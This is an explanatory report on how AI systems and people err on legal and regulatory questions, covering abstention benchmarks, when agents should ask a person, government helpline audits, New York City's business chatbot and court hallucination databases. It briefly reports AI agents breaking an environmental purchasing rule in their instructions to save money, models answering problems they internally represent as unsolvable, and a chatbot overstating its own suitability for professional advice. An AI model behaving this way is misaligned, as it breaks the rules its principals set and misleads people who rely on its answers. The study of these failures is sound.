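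The argument also applies to models that search, because a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues show that the tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing this causes. Their bound, which is based on facts seen only once in the training data, suggests that part of it comes from the first stage of training.

Evidence on reasoning models supports the idea that rewards matter. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. They tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details, among other problems, and found that making models larger helped little. Lou and Shin infer from this result that the training that raises scores on legal benchmarks could make models less reliable for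 people who leave out important facts. That is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements on legal questions.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, yet fail to say when it isn't. Reasoning itself may therefore not be the cause of this failure. If models already have the information, rewarding them for using it during training should help.

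Two experiments on small models suggest that training can teach a model when to decline, although neither involved law. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer when it could, and otherwise to decline and explain what was missing. On unanswerable questions, it did about as well as larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. *REIN* (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to abstain when an answer was unreliable. They declined about a tenth of the questions on tests of mathematics and common sense, but the share of all questions they answered correctly still rose from about 65% to 72%, so abstention training doesn't have to make a model less useful.

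### How often leading models guess

The best current models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an autumn 2026 test of factual knowledge in six fields including law, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, compared with 46 for Claude Fable 5.1, although Claude answered more questions correctly. The published scores imply roughly these results:

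| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

A model with more knowledge can therefore be the worse choice for an agent. If the penalty for each wrong answer were nine points instead of one, Gemini would score about 17 and Claude about −130. This comparison slightly disadvantages Claude, because a model might guess less if its instructions stated the higher penalty. The figures also combine all six fields, so the gap in law may be larger or smaller.

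Some models have become much more willing to abstain. In the first version of the test, the lowest hallucination rate was 26%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. A year later, the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The questions changed between the two versions, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.

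### "I found no rule" as an answer

One important way these tests are easier than a legality check is that the model doesn't have to account for laws it hasn't read. In Demir's test, a model can answer "none of these" after judging only the five holdings it was given. An agent that reports "I found no rule" in a legality check is also making a claim about every law it hasn't read. The report looks like abstention, but if the agent then acts, it has treated the report as a confident answer that no rule applies.

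The closest experiment, in *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), uses South Korea's fire-safety rules. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 3,395 multiple-choice questions, each of which requires two linked provisions to answer. One question is about the rule for when a floor counts as "windowless", which compares the floor's openings with its floor area. The fire-safety decree gives the rule but leaves the definition of floor area to a building decree. The researchers gave models only the first provision and told them to choose "cannot be determined" if the information was insufficient.

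When one of the two provisions needed to answer a question was missing, GPT-4o abstained 72% of the time, and four smaller open models did so 43–54% of the time. With both provisions, all five models answered 79–86% of the questions correctly. Further training on legal text made two of the open models more accurate when they had both provisions, but less likely to abstain when one was missing. A company that trains its own legal model should therefore test both how accurately it answers and how often it abstains when a provision is missing. All five models are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

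Even this gap is easier to notice than those an agent often faces, because the provision the model could see referred to the missing one. The bicycle shop's agent might read the federal shipping rule and the state's certification rule and find no sign that the city has a stricter rule.

A failed search is also weak evidence that no rule exists. Chae and colleagues tested search programs on 876 real questions that people had sent to the fire agency. The best program found 55% of the relevant provisions in its top ten results and 75% in its top 50. How confident an agent should be after finding nothing depends on this recall, r, and on the chance before the search that a rule exists, q. If the search never reports a rule that doesn't apply, the chance that it missed one is:

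q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + 1 − q)

Suppose that 30% of towns restrict some kind of sign and that the search finds 75% of such rules. If the search finds nothing in a town, there is still about a 10% chance that the town has a rule. If the search found 95% of such rules, that chance would fall to about 2%. If only 5% of towns had such a rule, the chance would be 1.3% even with the search that finds 75% of them.

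An agent doesn't know q or r, but it can estimate them. A survey of similar towns would give a rough value for q. The agent's developer could estimate r by testing the agent in places where a lawyer has listed all the applicable rules.

Comparing two separate searches also gives a rough estimate of how many rules were missed. If one search finds eight rules, another finds six, and four appear in both, the first search found four of the second's six. This suggests that the first search has a recall of two thirds, so there are about 12 rules in total. The searches found ten between them, so they missed about two. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the searches are independent, and two searches by the same model will tend to miss the same obscure rules.

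### When an agent should ask a person

Once an agent has an estimate of the chance that it has missed a rule, the decision to ask depends on the costs. Call that chance p, the cost of missing a rule M, and the cost of a needless query N. Acting without asking costs p × M on average. Asking costs (1 − p) × N, if the person always finds the missing rule and a query that finds one counts as worth the time. The agent should therefore ask when:

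p × M > (1 − p) × N, which means p > N / (M + N)

The table assumes that a needless query costs $50 of somebody's time.

| Cost of missing a rule | Ask if the chance of a missed rule is above | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50% | 50% |
| $200 | 20% | 80% |
| $2,000 | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| $20,000 | 0.25% | 99.75% |

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty based on the same calculation. If missing a rule is 40 times as bad as making a needless query, a test with the right incentives would subtract 40 points for each wrong answer of "no rule applies".

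These thresholds are demanding compared with measured error rates. In the unemployment insurance test, the original answer key listed a provision in about 11% of the cases where STARA reported none and about 36% of those where Lexis+ AI reported none. If a missed rule costs $2,000, an agent using either tool should ask a person every time the tool finds nothing. If it costs $200, the agent can act on STARA's answer but should still ask a person when Lexis+ AI finds nothing. Both tools' error rates would be lower for rarer kinds of rule.

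People miss rules too, which makes asking them less valuable. If the person finds the missing rule only half the time, the threshold for asking doubles, from 2.4% to 4.9% in the $2,000 case. But an agent that will repeat an act should have a lower threshold, because one question can resolve the legal issue for many identical sales, and each unlawful sale adds to the cost of a mistake.

The calculation also fails if the agent is overconfident. Suppose it puts the chance of a missed rule at 1% when the true figure is 10%. If a missed rule costs $2,000, the agent will act without asking, which costs $200 on average, compared with $45 for asking. GPT-6 Luna's 91% confidence in its wrong answers suggests that such errors could be common when a model reports its own confidence. A tool's measured miss rate on similar questions is a better basis for the decision, but these rates exist for only a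 few areas of law. In other areas, the agent's owner mostly has to guess at the threshold, and should have the agent ask more often when a mistake would be expensive.

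## How often agency helplines, tax preparers and lawyers get it right

In 2025, federal auditors posing as taxpayers got wrong answers in 28 of 61 visits to walk-in tax offices. In a study published in October 2025, lawyers working without AI scored 69% on legal research questions, while four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. Since people also make mistakes, AI shouldn't be held to a standard of perfection. But the human tests used different questions and scoring from most AI tests, so few of the figures are directly comparable.

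### Medicare billing questions

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays doctors under a large body of statutes, regulations and policies. In the early 2000s, its contractors ran call centres that explained these rules to doctors' offices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 61 test calls and reported in 2002 that 85% of the answers were incorrect or incomplete.

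GAO's *Medicare* (2004) reports a larger test with even worse results. GAO staff made 300 calls to 34 call centres, asking each of four billing questions 75 times. They took the questions from the contractors' own lists of frequently asked questions. The agency that runs Medicare could object to unsuitable questions beforehand, and it also checked the grading. Only 12 answers (4%) were correct and complete, 125 were partly correct or incomplete, and 163 were incorrect. The 4% figure reflects a strict standard, since 46% of the answers were at least partly correct.

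Many of the errors were omissions. One question was about billing for several operations on the same patient on the same day. Medicare normally pays in full for the first and less for the second, but may pay more in unusual circumstances. In 56% of the calls, the employee gave the general rule and left out the exception. Language models make the same kind of mistake. For example, one left out the extensions when it turned a regulation on clinical trials into a program.

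Finding the rule was also hard. When asked about services delivered by therapy students, employees referred callers to 13 different sources. Twelve were wrong or incomplete. The thirteenth contained the test question itself, but only part of the answer appeared there, and the rest was elsewhere in the document. Medicare was changing about 200 policies a year at the time, and some employees still worked from paper copies.

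Medicare's helpline for patients was more accurate. GAO made 420 calls to 1-800-MEDICARE in July 2004 and got accurate answers on 61% of them, inaccurate answers on 29% and no answer on 10%. One likely reason patients got better answers than doctors is that Medicare prepared scripts for patients' questions but not for doctors' billing questions. Employees had to score at least 90% on a written exam before taking calls, so a high exam score was a poor guide to accuracy on the phone. A high benchmark score may also be a poor guide to how accurately an AI tool answers real questions.

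GAO later tested companies that sell Medicare drug plans and got accurate and complete answers in about a third of 864 calls. The rate varied by call centre from 20% to 60%, and employees of the same centre sometimes contradicted each other. At three centres, some employees refused to name the cheapest plan because they believed company policy forbade it, while their colleagues named it.

All these tests are about 20 years old, so they don't show how accurate Medicare's helplines are today.

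### Tax questions asked in person

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) sends auditors without warning to the walk-in offices of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. For *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026), auditors made 91 visits in early 2025 and asked one of three questions each time.

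In 61 visits, an employee dealt with the question in full, and 33 of the answers (54%) were correct. In another 19 visits, the auditor got only a brief reply that was incomplete or inaccurate, usually with advice to make an appointment. If those replies count as wrong answers, accuracy falls to 41%. In the remaining 11 visits, a guard turned the auditor away or the office was unexpectedly closed.

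Twenty of the 28 wrong answers were to the same question. The auditor, recently married and filing a joint tax return, asked about getting a share of any refund when the spouse owed tax from an earlier year. The IRS calls its procedure for this "injured spouse", but the question didn't use that term. Employees may not have connected the situation with the procedure, much as a search for "e-bike" fails to match New York's battery rules. If the auditors asked the three questions about equally often, almost every answer to this one was wrong, and a second opinion from another office would have been little help.

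The employees had a tool that would have given them the answer. It asks a series of questions about the taxpayer's situation and then generates a reply, which TIGTA used as the answer key. The IRS requires employees to use the tool for tax law questions and can discipline those who refuse, but the auditors saw that some did not use it. Similarly, in the test on Thai law, four open-weight models never used the search tool they had.

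TIGTA chose offices near its auditors instead of sampling at random, so 54% is not a national estimate. It is also unclear whether the service has become less accurate over time. *Taxpayer Experience at the Taxpayer Assistance Centers Could Be Improved* reports scores of 51% for 2002, 70% for 2003 and 67% for 2004, and TIGTA's *Customer Service at Taxpayer Assistance Centers Showed Improvement During the 2006 Filing Season* reports 73%. But the 2006 test used 47 different scenarios, while the test that produced the 54% score used only three questions, so one difficult question can account for most of the drop.

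Other recent tests were smaller. Auditors who visited 16 offices in 2023 found the help generally accurate (TIGTA, 2024). The following year, auditors got inaccurate or incomplete answers in eight of the 19 visits where they received help (TIGTA, 2025).

### Why the tax agency's own score is higher

The IRS reports much higher accuracy for its telephone service. In its 2027 budget request, it says employees answered 86.3% of tax law questions correctly in the 2025 fiscal year, below its target of 89% and down from 92.8% in 2021. The figure appears to come from an internal group that listens to a random sample of recorded calls.

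One reason for the gap is that the internal score covers whatever callers ask, including many easy questions, while an auditor's test covers a few questions the auditor chose. The auditor also knows all the facts and the correct answer in advance, whereas someone reviewing a recording knows only what the caller said and may not notice that the employee failed to ask about a relevant fact.

Internal reviewers can also be too lenient. GAO found this at Medicare's call centres. Each employee answered more than 1,700 calls a month, and supervisors had to check only three of them. The standard for an accurate call was vague, and a call could meet it even if the employee only referred the caller elsewhere. When officials from the agency that runs Medicare listened in, they often lacked the expertise to judge whether an answer was right.

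The IRS, by contrast, doesn't seem to have graded itself more generously than auditors did. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026) found inaccurate information in 14 of 200 recorded calls from early 2025, or 7%. Most of these calls were about people's own accounts, such as a balance due or a possible identity theft. The agency's own score for account questions that year was 85.2%, implying an error rate of about 15%. The two reviews covered different sets of calls and may have counted errors differently.

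The choice of questions therefore probably explains much of the difference between 86% on the phone and 54% in person, although the staff and offices also differed. There is a similar gap between the scores of Thomson Reuters' research tool in the company's internal tests and in the outside audit. An internal score may better reflect the average user's experience, but an outside test is more useful for finding which questions get wrong answers.

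### Undercover visits to tax preparers

More than half of American taxpayers pay someone to prepare their tax return. In February 2014, GAO investigators posed as customers at 19 randomly selected offices of tax preparation chains in one metropolitan area. McTigue (2014) reports in *Paid Tax Return Preparers* that only two of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund. Four others were within $52 of it, and the remaining 13 overstated it by $100 to $3,718. In 2006, investigators had found mistakes at all 19 offices they visited.

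The investigators used two stories. One was about a waitress with two children, only one of whom lived with her, and cash tips that didn't appear on her employer's wage form. The other was about a mechanic and his wife, who both had income from side jobs. GAO worked out the correct returns with help from a congressional tax committee. The investigators had guidance on how to answer the preparers' questions consistently.

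In 12 of the 19 visits, the preparer left out income the investigator had mentioned, such as the tips. Three of the ten preparers who saw the waitress also claimed a tax credit for the child who didn't live with her. One of them asked how much time the child spent with her and consulted the office manager, but still got the rule wrong. Leaving out the tips and claiming both children raised her refund from $3,804 to $7,522.

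Not all of these errors came from ignorance of the law. Two preparers clearly knew that the mechanic's side income affected his refund, because they showed him the refund with and without it, but they still left the income out. Their behaviour resembles that of the AI agents that had an environmental purchasing rule in their instructions and broke it to save money.

All 19 preparers correctly left out a credit for child-care expenses, but many gave a missing Social Security number as the reason. The mechanic was actually ineligible because he and his wife had paid for child care while running errands, not while working. Those preparers might have wrongly claimed the credit if he had supplied the number.

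Nineteen visits in one area can't give a national error rate. GAO also avoided law firms, accounting firms and independent preparers, so the results are weak evidence about better-qualified professionals. Tax audits provide a broader but less direct measure. McTigue estimates that 60% of professionally prepared returns from 2006 to 2009 contained an error that changed the tax due or the refund, compared with 50% of returns that people prepared themselves. But preparers tend to get the more complicated returns, and clients don't always tell them everything.

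GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) still relies on the undercover visits from 2006 and 2014 and reports no newer ones. It also shows that about two thirds of the 870,000 registered preparers have no professional credentials. In most states, anyone can prepare tax returns for pay without passing a test.

### Lawyers against four AI products

Vals AI's VLAIR study is the most direct comparison between lawyers and AI. It gave the same 200 questions to lawyers, ChatGPT and the three specialist legal products. Six large law firms helped write the questions and reference answers, which covered federal and state statutes, regulations and court decisions.

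The lawyers came from a US law firm and had experience researching the law for clients. They could use any resource except generative AI, and had two weeks to submit written answers. They averaged about 23 minutes per question, according to LawNext. Vals AI collected the AI answers in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer, after Vals AI removed details that would have identified its source.

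Accuracy counted for half of the score, citing the right authorities for 40% and clear presentation for 10%. The lawyers scored 69% overall and the AI products 74–78%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71%, ChatGPT 80% and the legal products 78–81%.

A score of 69% does not mean that the lawyers were wrong 31% of the time. An answer got two of the three accuracy points if it reached the right conclusion but had minor errors or omissions, and two of the three citation points if its sources were valid but weaker than those in the reference answer. With full marks for presentation, such an answer scores:

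0.5 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.70

The lawyers could therefore have reached the right conclusion every time and still averaged about 70%. They also scored zero less often than the AI products, partly because two of the products sometimes crashed and returned nothing. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost points because their short answers omitted parts of the reference answer. For an agent, a completely wrong answer is usually worse than a brief one, so the lawyers' lower average may exaggerate their disadvantage.

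Short answers can also leave out something important. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. It generally doesn't, but there are exceptions, such as when an association works for its members' financial benefit. The lawyers didn't explain the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products did and scored 80–100%.

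On a question about a "sponsor" in California who sells through an "unlicensed broker", the lawyers recognised that the issue was selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because they mistook it for a real estate question or failed to find the right provisions.

Vals AI reports that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of nine points on the questions where they did better. Those margins would give the AI products an overall lead of about 21 points, but their actual lead was five to nine. Vals AI must have calculated the margins on some other basis, so the overall scores are safer to use.

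The study provides little evidence on surveys of state law, because only one question covered all fifty states. Counsel Stack timed out on it, and Alexi summarised a secondary source without checking each state's law. The lawyers and ChatGPT gave correct answers but cited few authoritative sources. Products with a special function for such surveys might have done better, but the study didn't test this. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction than on the others, although ChatGPT's were not lower.

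LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis gave no reason for not taking part in the study. vLex agreed to enter its Vincent AI and then withdrew, saying the study was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI had a commercial relationship with at least one participant.

### Why the human and AI rates are hard to compare

Most of the other human rates come from different questions. The 4% for Medicare billing and the 54% for walk-in tax help each depend on only three or four questions, so other questions could have produced very different figures. The scoring differs too, and Legal Research Bench gives no partial credit. The lawyers' 69% therefore doesn't mean they are better than the leading search agents of November 2026, which passed about 56% of the questions in that test.

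People can also ask for missing facts. One of TIGTA's questions was whether someone who had bought a home and soon sold it to relocate for work owed tax on the sale. The answer depends on details the auditor hadn't given, such as whether the sale made a profit. An employee can ask for them, but most AI tests require an answer to the question as written. The lawyers in the Vals study couldn't ask questions either, which probably put them at a disadvantage compared with their normal work. However, TIGTA found that some phone answers were inaccurate because employees asked too few questions.

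Staff who don't know an answer can abstain by referring the person asking to someone else. In 2003, IRS guidelines told walk-in staff to refer questions beyond their training to the phone lines or an online service. TIGTA auditors asked 138 questions that spring and counted 100 correct answers and 34 incorrect ones. Only four fell into any other category, so the employees rarely declined to answer. Like the language models that named a court case for nearly every question, they usually gave an answer even when they didn't know the right one.

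A tax preparer who understates a client's tax by taking an unreasonable position can owe a penalty of at least $1,000, and a client can sue a lawyer for negligent advice. These risks may make professionals more careful, but the preparers in the undercover visits made serious errors despite the penalties. Liability mainly determines who pays for an error. Government helplines offer less protection, since the IRS can still bill taxpayers for unpaid tax after they follow a wrong answer from one of its offices.

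### Where AI now matches or beats people

By Vals AI's scoring, AI products did better in July 2025 than lawyers working without AI on written research questions about US law. The gap has probably widened since, because models have improved a lot. But the questions included instructions on where to look, such as "Search California primary law", so the result shows less about finding which body of law applies. The question about the unlicensed broker suggests that lawyers had an advantage there. The result also doesn't show how AI compares with lawyers who use it.

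AI can also do better than people at searching a long legal code for every provision of a defined kind. STARA did so with state unemployment law and San Francisco's code, after experts had described what to look for.

A leading model with web search would probably answer more than 54% of common tax questions correctly, the rate walk-in staff achieved, since many websites explain the rules. This is a guess, because TIGTA tested only people. Auditors could test this at little cost by asking an AI agent the same questions whenever they visit an office. A similar test on obscure local rules would be more informative about agents, but someone would first have to establish the right answers.

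Neither people nor AI did well at noticing a rule that nobody had mentioned. In the copyright test, people without legal training and the best models broke the law about equally often when the instructions didn't mention it. Lawyers would presumably do better, but the Vals study didn't measure how much better, because they knew from every question that there was a legal issue to research.

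## What government chatbots and court filings show about errors in use

From October 2023 until early 2026, New York City ran an official chatbot that gave businesses wrong answers about well-known rules. By late November 2026, a public database of court cases listed 2,334 matters involving AI hallucinations. Such records show that wrong legal answers reach people who may act on them, but they don't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the right answers. Controlled tests suggest that misgrounded answers and missed rules are more common than invented citations, although the records make invented citations look like the main problem.

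### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched the chatbot to help business owners check city rules, as part of an overhaul of its digital services called MyCity. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised reliable information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, reporters from the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY published the results of testing it with questions a small business might ask.

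The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that New York City's business chatbot said businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. The chatbot also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the law allows only in rare circumstances. Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* adds that it was wrong about whether businesses must tell staff about schedule changes.

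These are the most dangerous kind of omission error for a business. The answer "Yes, you can refuse cash" implies that no rule forbids it, but the city had passed a law against it in 2020. The rules the chatbot missed were not obscure, and they included even the minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

The answers were also inconsistent. A tenants' lawyer asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and it answered with a firm no. When reporters repeated the question word for word, they got very different answers, possibly because the city was changing the system at the time.

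Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online while admitting it was "wrong in some areas". The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some of the answers and apparently limited the questions it would accept.

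In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February, the city had taken it down, nearly two years after the first reports of its errors.

This is good evidence that an official tool can get basic rules wrong and stay online long afterwards. It doesn't give an error rate, because the reporters were looking for failures and The Markup doesn't report how many questions they asked in total. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024), adds little because it is an AI-generated summary that appears to restate the press reports. The chatbot is also old, and a current model with web search would probably say correctly that New York shops have to accept cash.

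### Simplified answers about tax and immigration

The IRS has offered an online Interactive Tax Assistant since 2010. It uses a decision tree rather than a language model, asking a fixed series of questions that lead to an answer the agency prepared in advance. It receives more than two and a half million visits in a typical year.

In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied tools like this across the federal government. The tax assistant was often accurate on simple matters such as filing deadlines. On slightly harder questions, it gave simplified answers that departed from the law. Blank and Osofsky call this "simplexity", meaning that the government presents complex or unsettled law as if it were simple and clear.

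In one example, a car salesman asks the assistant whether he can deduct the cost of an MBA from his taxable income. After he answers a few questions, the assistant tells him that he can. It doesn't mention that the IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, with mixed results.

Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, discusses a similar example about an employee of a large company. The assistant's answer was that the education expense was deductible, and it included the decisive rule, that employees can no longer deduct such expenses, only as an afterthought. If the car salesman is also an employee, the answer he got was plainly wrong rather than debatable.

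Some simplifications cost taxpayers money instead. A student with a swimming scholarship might answer that the whole scholarship was payment for required services, because she had to stay fit and eligible to compete. The assistant's answer would then be that she must pay tax on it, which may be wrong.

Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS accepts wrong answers for some people to give simple, correct answers to most. If so, many of these omissions are deliberate, and a better language model relying on the same guidance would not prevent them. This matters for search agents because they may well find an agency's plain-language page before they find the statute. Professionals rely on such pages too. In Cauble's survey of 143 tax preparers, 59% mentioned informal IRS guidance or the IRS website when asked which sources they would consult on a client's question.

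The clearest omission comes from Emma, the US immigration agency's chatbot, which sorts typed questions into categories and returns a prepared answer. Blank and Osofsky asked it whether permanent residents can leave the country for eight months. Emma answered that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent resident status. That is true, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence needed to become a citizen. Emma left this out because the question didn't mention citizenship, whereas a lawyer might have raised it. An agent can miss § 20-610 in the same way when its owner asks only about shipping.

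These examples are hypothetical cases that Blank and Osofsky chose, so they don't show how often the tools mislead people. The agencies typically evaluate the tools by surveying users, which is a poor way to detect omissions because users can't report an exception they have never heard of.

The simplifications could also affect tests of people. The answer key for the 2025 visits to walk-in tax offices appears to have come from the staff version of the tax assistant. If the tool leaves out an exception, an employee who mentioned that exception could have lost credit.

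According to Cauble, federal agencies had avoided using generative AI for this kind of guidance as of 2025 because of the greater risk that its answers would depart from the law. Tax software companies were less cautious. In March 2024, a Washington Post columnist tested the AI assistants in TurboTax and H&R Block with the help of two tax professionals. *TurboTax and H&R Block Chatbots Are Unhelpful or Wrong* (Steinhardt, 2024) reports that the assistants were wrong or unhelpful as much as half the time, while WNYC Studios' *It's Time Again* puts the share at more than half.

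One question was about a student from California who goes to college in Arizona. H&R Block's assistant answered that she has to file tax returns in both states, but she typically has to file in Arizona only if she earns money there. The assistant reported a duty that might not exist, the opposite of MyCity's errors. TurboTax's assistant gave irrelevant advice about credits and extensions. Its owner, Intuit, has since improved the tool, according to Thomson Reuters' *Do Not Solely Rely on AI Tax Advice*, so the test is weak evidence about current versions.

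### How court cases enter Charlotin's database

In 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, although it also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

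Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database's coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. It had 1,455 matters on 17 May 2026, 2,203 in October and 2,334 when Robert's article appeared on 23 November.

Demir reports that, of the 2,203 matters in the October count, 1,264 were from 2026 and 933 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Many of the 933 may also involve invented cases. For instance, Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

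The database recorded 462 matters for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, but delays in finding cases may explain part of it. The first three quarters now total 1,273 matters, more than the database held for all of 2026 in October, so at least nine of them were added late. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise further.

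The errors may also be changing. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), a federal appeals court observed in February that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law.

### Why these counts give no error rate

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many documents people wrote with AI, including those without errors, and nobody knows that number. If people had filed 100,000 such documents, 2,334 with errors would be a rate of 2.3%. If they had filed 10 million, the rate would be 0.02%. Both rates would be ten times higher if courts noticed only a tenth of the filings with errors.

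Some published comparisons divide the number of documented errors by the wrong total. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. But many of the 40 million probably involved no AI, and the 955 include only errors that somebody caught and documented.

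Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 of the database's US cases in which lawyers were responsible for the filings. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less carefully, but the figure could also reflect how many court filings they produce, or that larger firms catch more of their errors before filing.

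The analysis also can't show which tools are safest. Only 34 of the 114 cases named a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 and Westlaw's tools in six, but that doesn't show ChatGPT is three times as risky, because we don't know how many lawyers used each. Lee (2026) gives a similar warning in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* about a British collection in which 64% of entries involve people representing themselves.

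Courts do not always establish whether AI produced a nonexistent case. Law360 Canada describes a keyword search of Canadian decisions that found 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI had produced them in 82 of the decisions, but did not establish the source in the other 29.

These records still show what kinds of error occur and how people miss them. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That may be right for invented citations, but the database can't support the same conclusion about omissions.

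### Why missed rules rarely appear

Fabricated citations were the most common type of error in the database up to December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). They are also the easiest to find, although a lookup can miss real cases because free databases lack some of them. Liu and colleagues tested AI citation checkers on 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find, and one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 66%.

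*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. Hicks notes that such errors can look like ordinary legal writing, and that catching them takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

If a brief overlooks a statute, the opponent may cite it and win. The court's decision will then look like any other decision against a weak argument, even if AI wrote the brief. Since the court has no reason to mention AI, the case won't enter the database.

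A made-up example shows how much uneven detection could distort the record. Suppose that 100 briefs cite an invented case, another 100 misrepresent a real one, and another 100 omit a governing statute. If courts detect 80, 50 and 5 of these, respectively, the record will contain 135 briefs, of which 59% involve an invented case and 4% an omission. The first two detection rates roughly match those of the weaker AI checkers in Liu and colleagues' test, and the third is a guess.

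Better checkers could change the mix of recorded errors even if the filings stayed the same. In that test, about 76% of the passages flagged by Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, contained a listed error, compared with 41% for the GPT-5 agent. If courts start using such tools, they will probably record more misrepresented cases.

Invented citations made up a smaller share of errors in controlled tests on statutes than in the court record. In the Colombian test, misgrounded citations far outnumbered invented ones. In the Thai test, even the best models with search missed relevant sections, but they invented almost none.

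Selection probably explains only part of this difference. Court filings rely heavily on case law, and models invent cases more easily than statute sections. Many people in the database also probably used free chatbots rather than tools connected to legal sources. Fabrication may therefore be a larger problem in briefs than in answers about regulations.

Reporters found MyCity's omissions because they already knew the rules and asked about them directly. People are unlikely to catch an agent's omissions this way if it acts without showing anyone its legal reasoning. If the bicycle shop's agent missed § 20-610 and a city inspector later found the uncertified battery, the city would probably record a violation by the shop without mentioning the agent.

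## What the error rates imply for agents that act many times

Even a small chance of missing a rule adds up when an agent acts thousands of times. In the illustrative case below, an agent that takes 10,000 actions commits about 13 breaches if it finds 87% of the less obvious rules that apply, and about 71 if it finds 29%. Nobody has measured most of the quantities used to calculate these totals, so the totals are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how often a real agent will break the law.

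### Expected breaches and false alarms

The expected number of breaches is the product of four quantities:

expected breaches = N × g × (1 − r) × b

N is the number of actions, and g is the share of them governed by a non-obvious rule, meaning one the agent has to look for. The recall is r, so 1 − r is the chance of missing the rule. The chance that the agent's default act (what it does if it knows of no rule) breaks the rule is b. The default act can comply by chance. For example, if all the bicycle shop's spare batteries happen to be certified to UL 2271, an agent that has never come across § 20-610 still meets the city's certification requirement.

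Suppose an online retailer's agent takes 10,000 actions, non-obvious rules govern 2% of them, and the agent's default action breaks the rule in half the cases where it misses one. Afane and colleagues measured the two recall figures for STARA and Lexis+ AI on unemployment insurance law.

1. Non-obvious rules govern 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 actions.
2. With a recall of 0.87, the agent misses the rule in 200 × 0.13 = 26 of them. With a recall of 0.29, it misses the rule in 142.
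3. Half of these misses lead to a breach, which makes 13 breaches in the first case and 71 in the second.

Recall would have to reach 0.99 to bring the expected number of breaches down to one. Even then, the chance of at least one breach would be about 63%.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. If non-obvious rules govern 20% of the actions rather than 2%, the agent commits 130 breaches instead of 13. This share is probably the hardest term to estimate, because measuring it requires a complete list of the rules that apply to a sample of actions.

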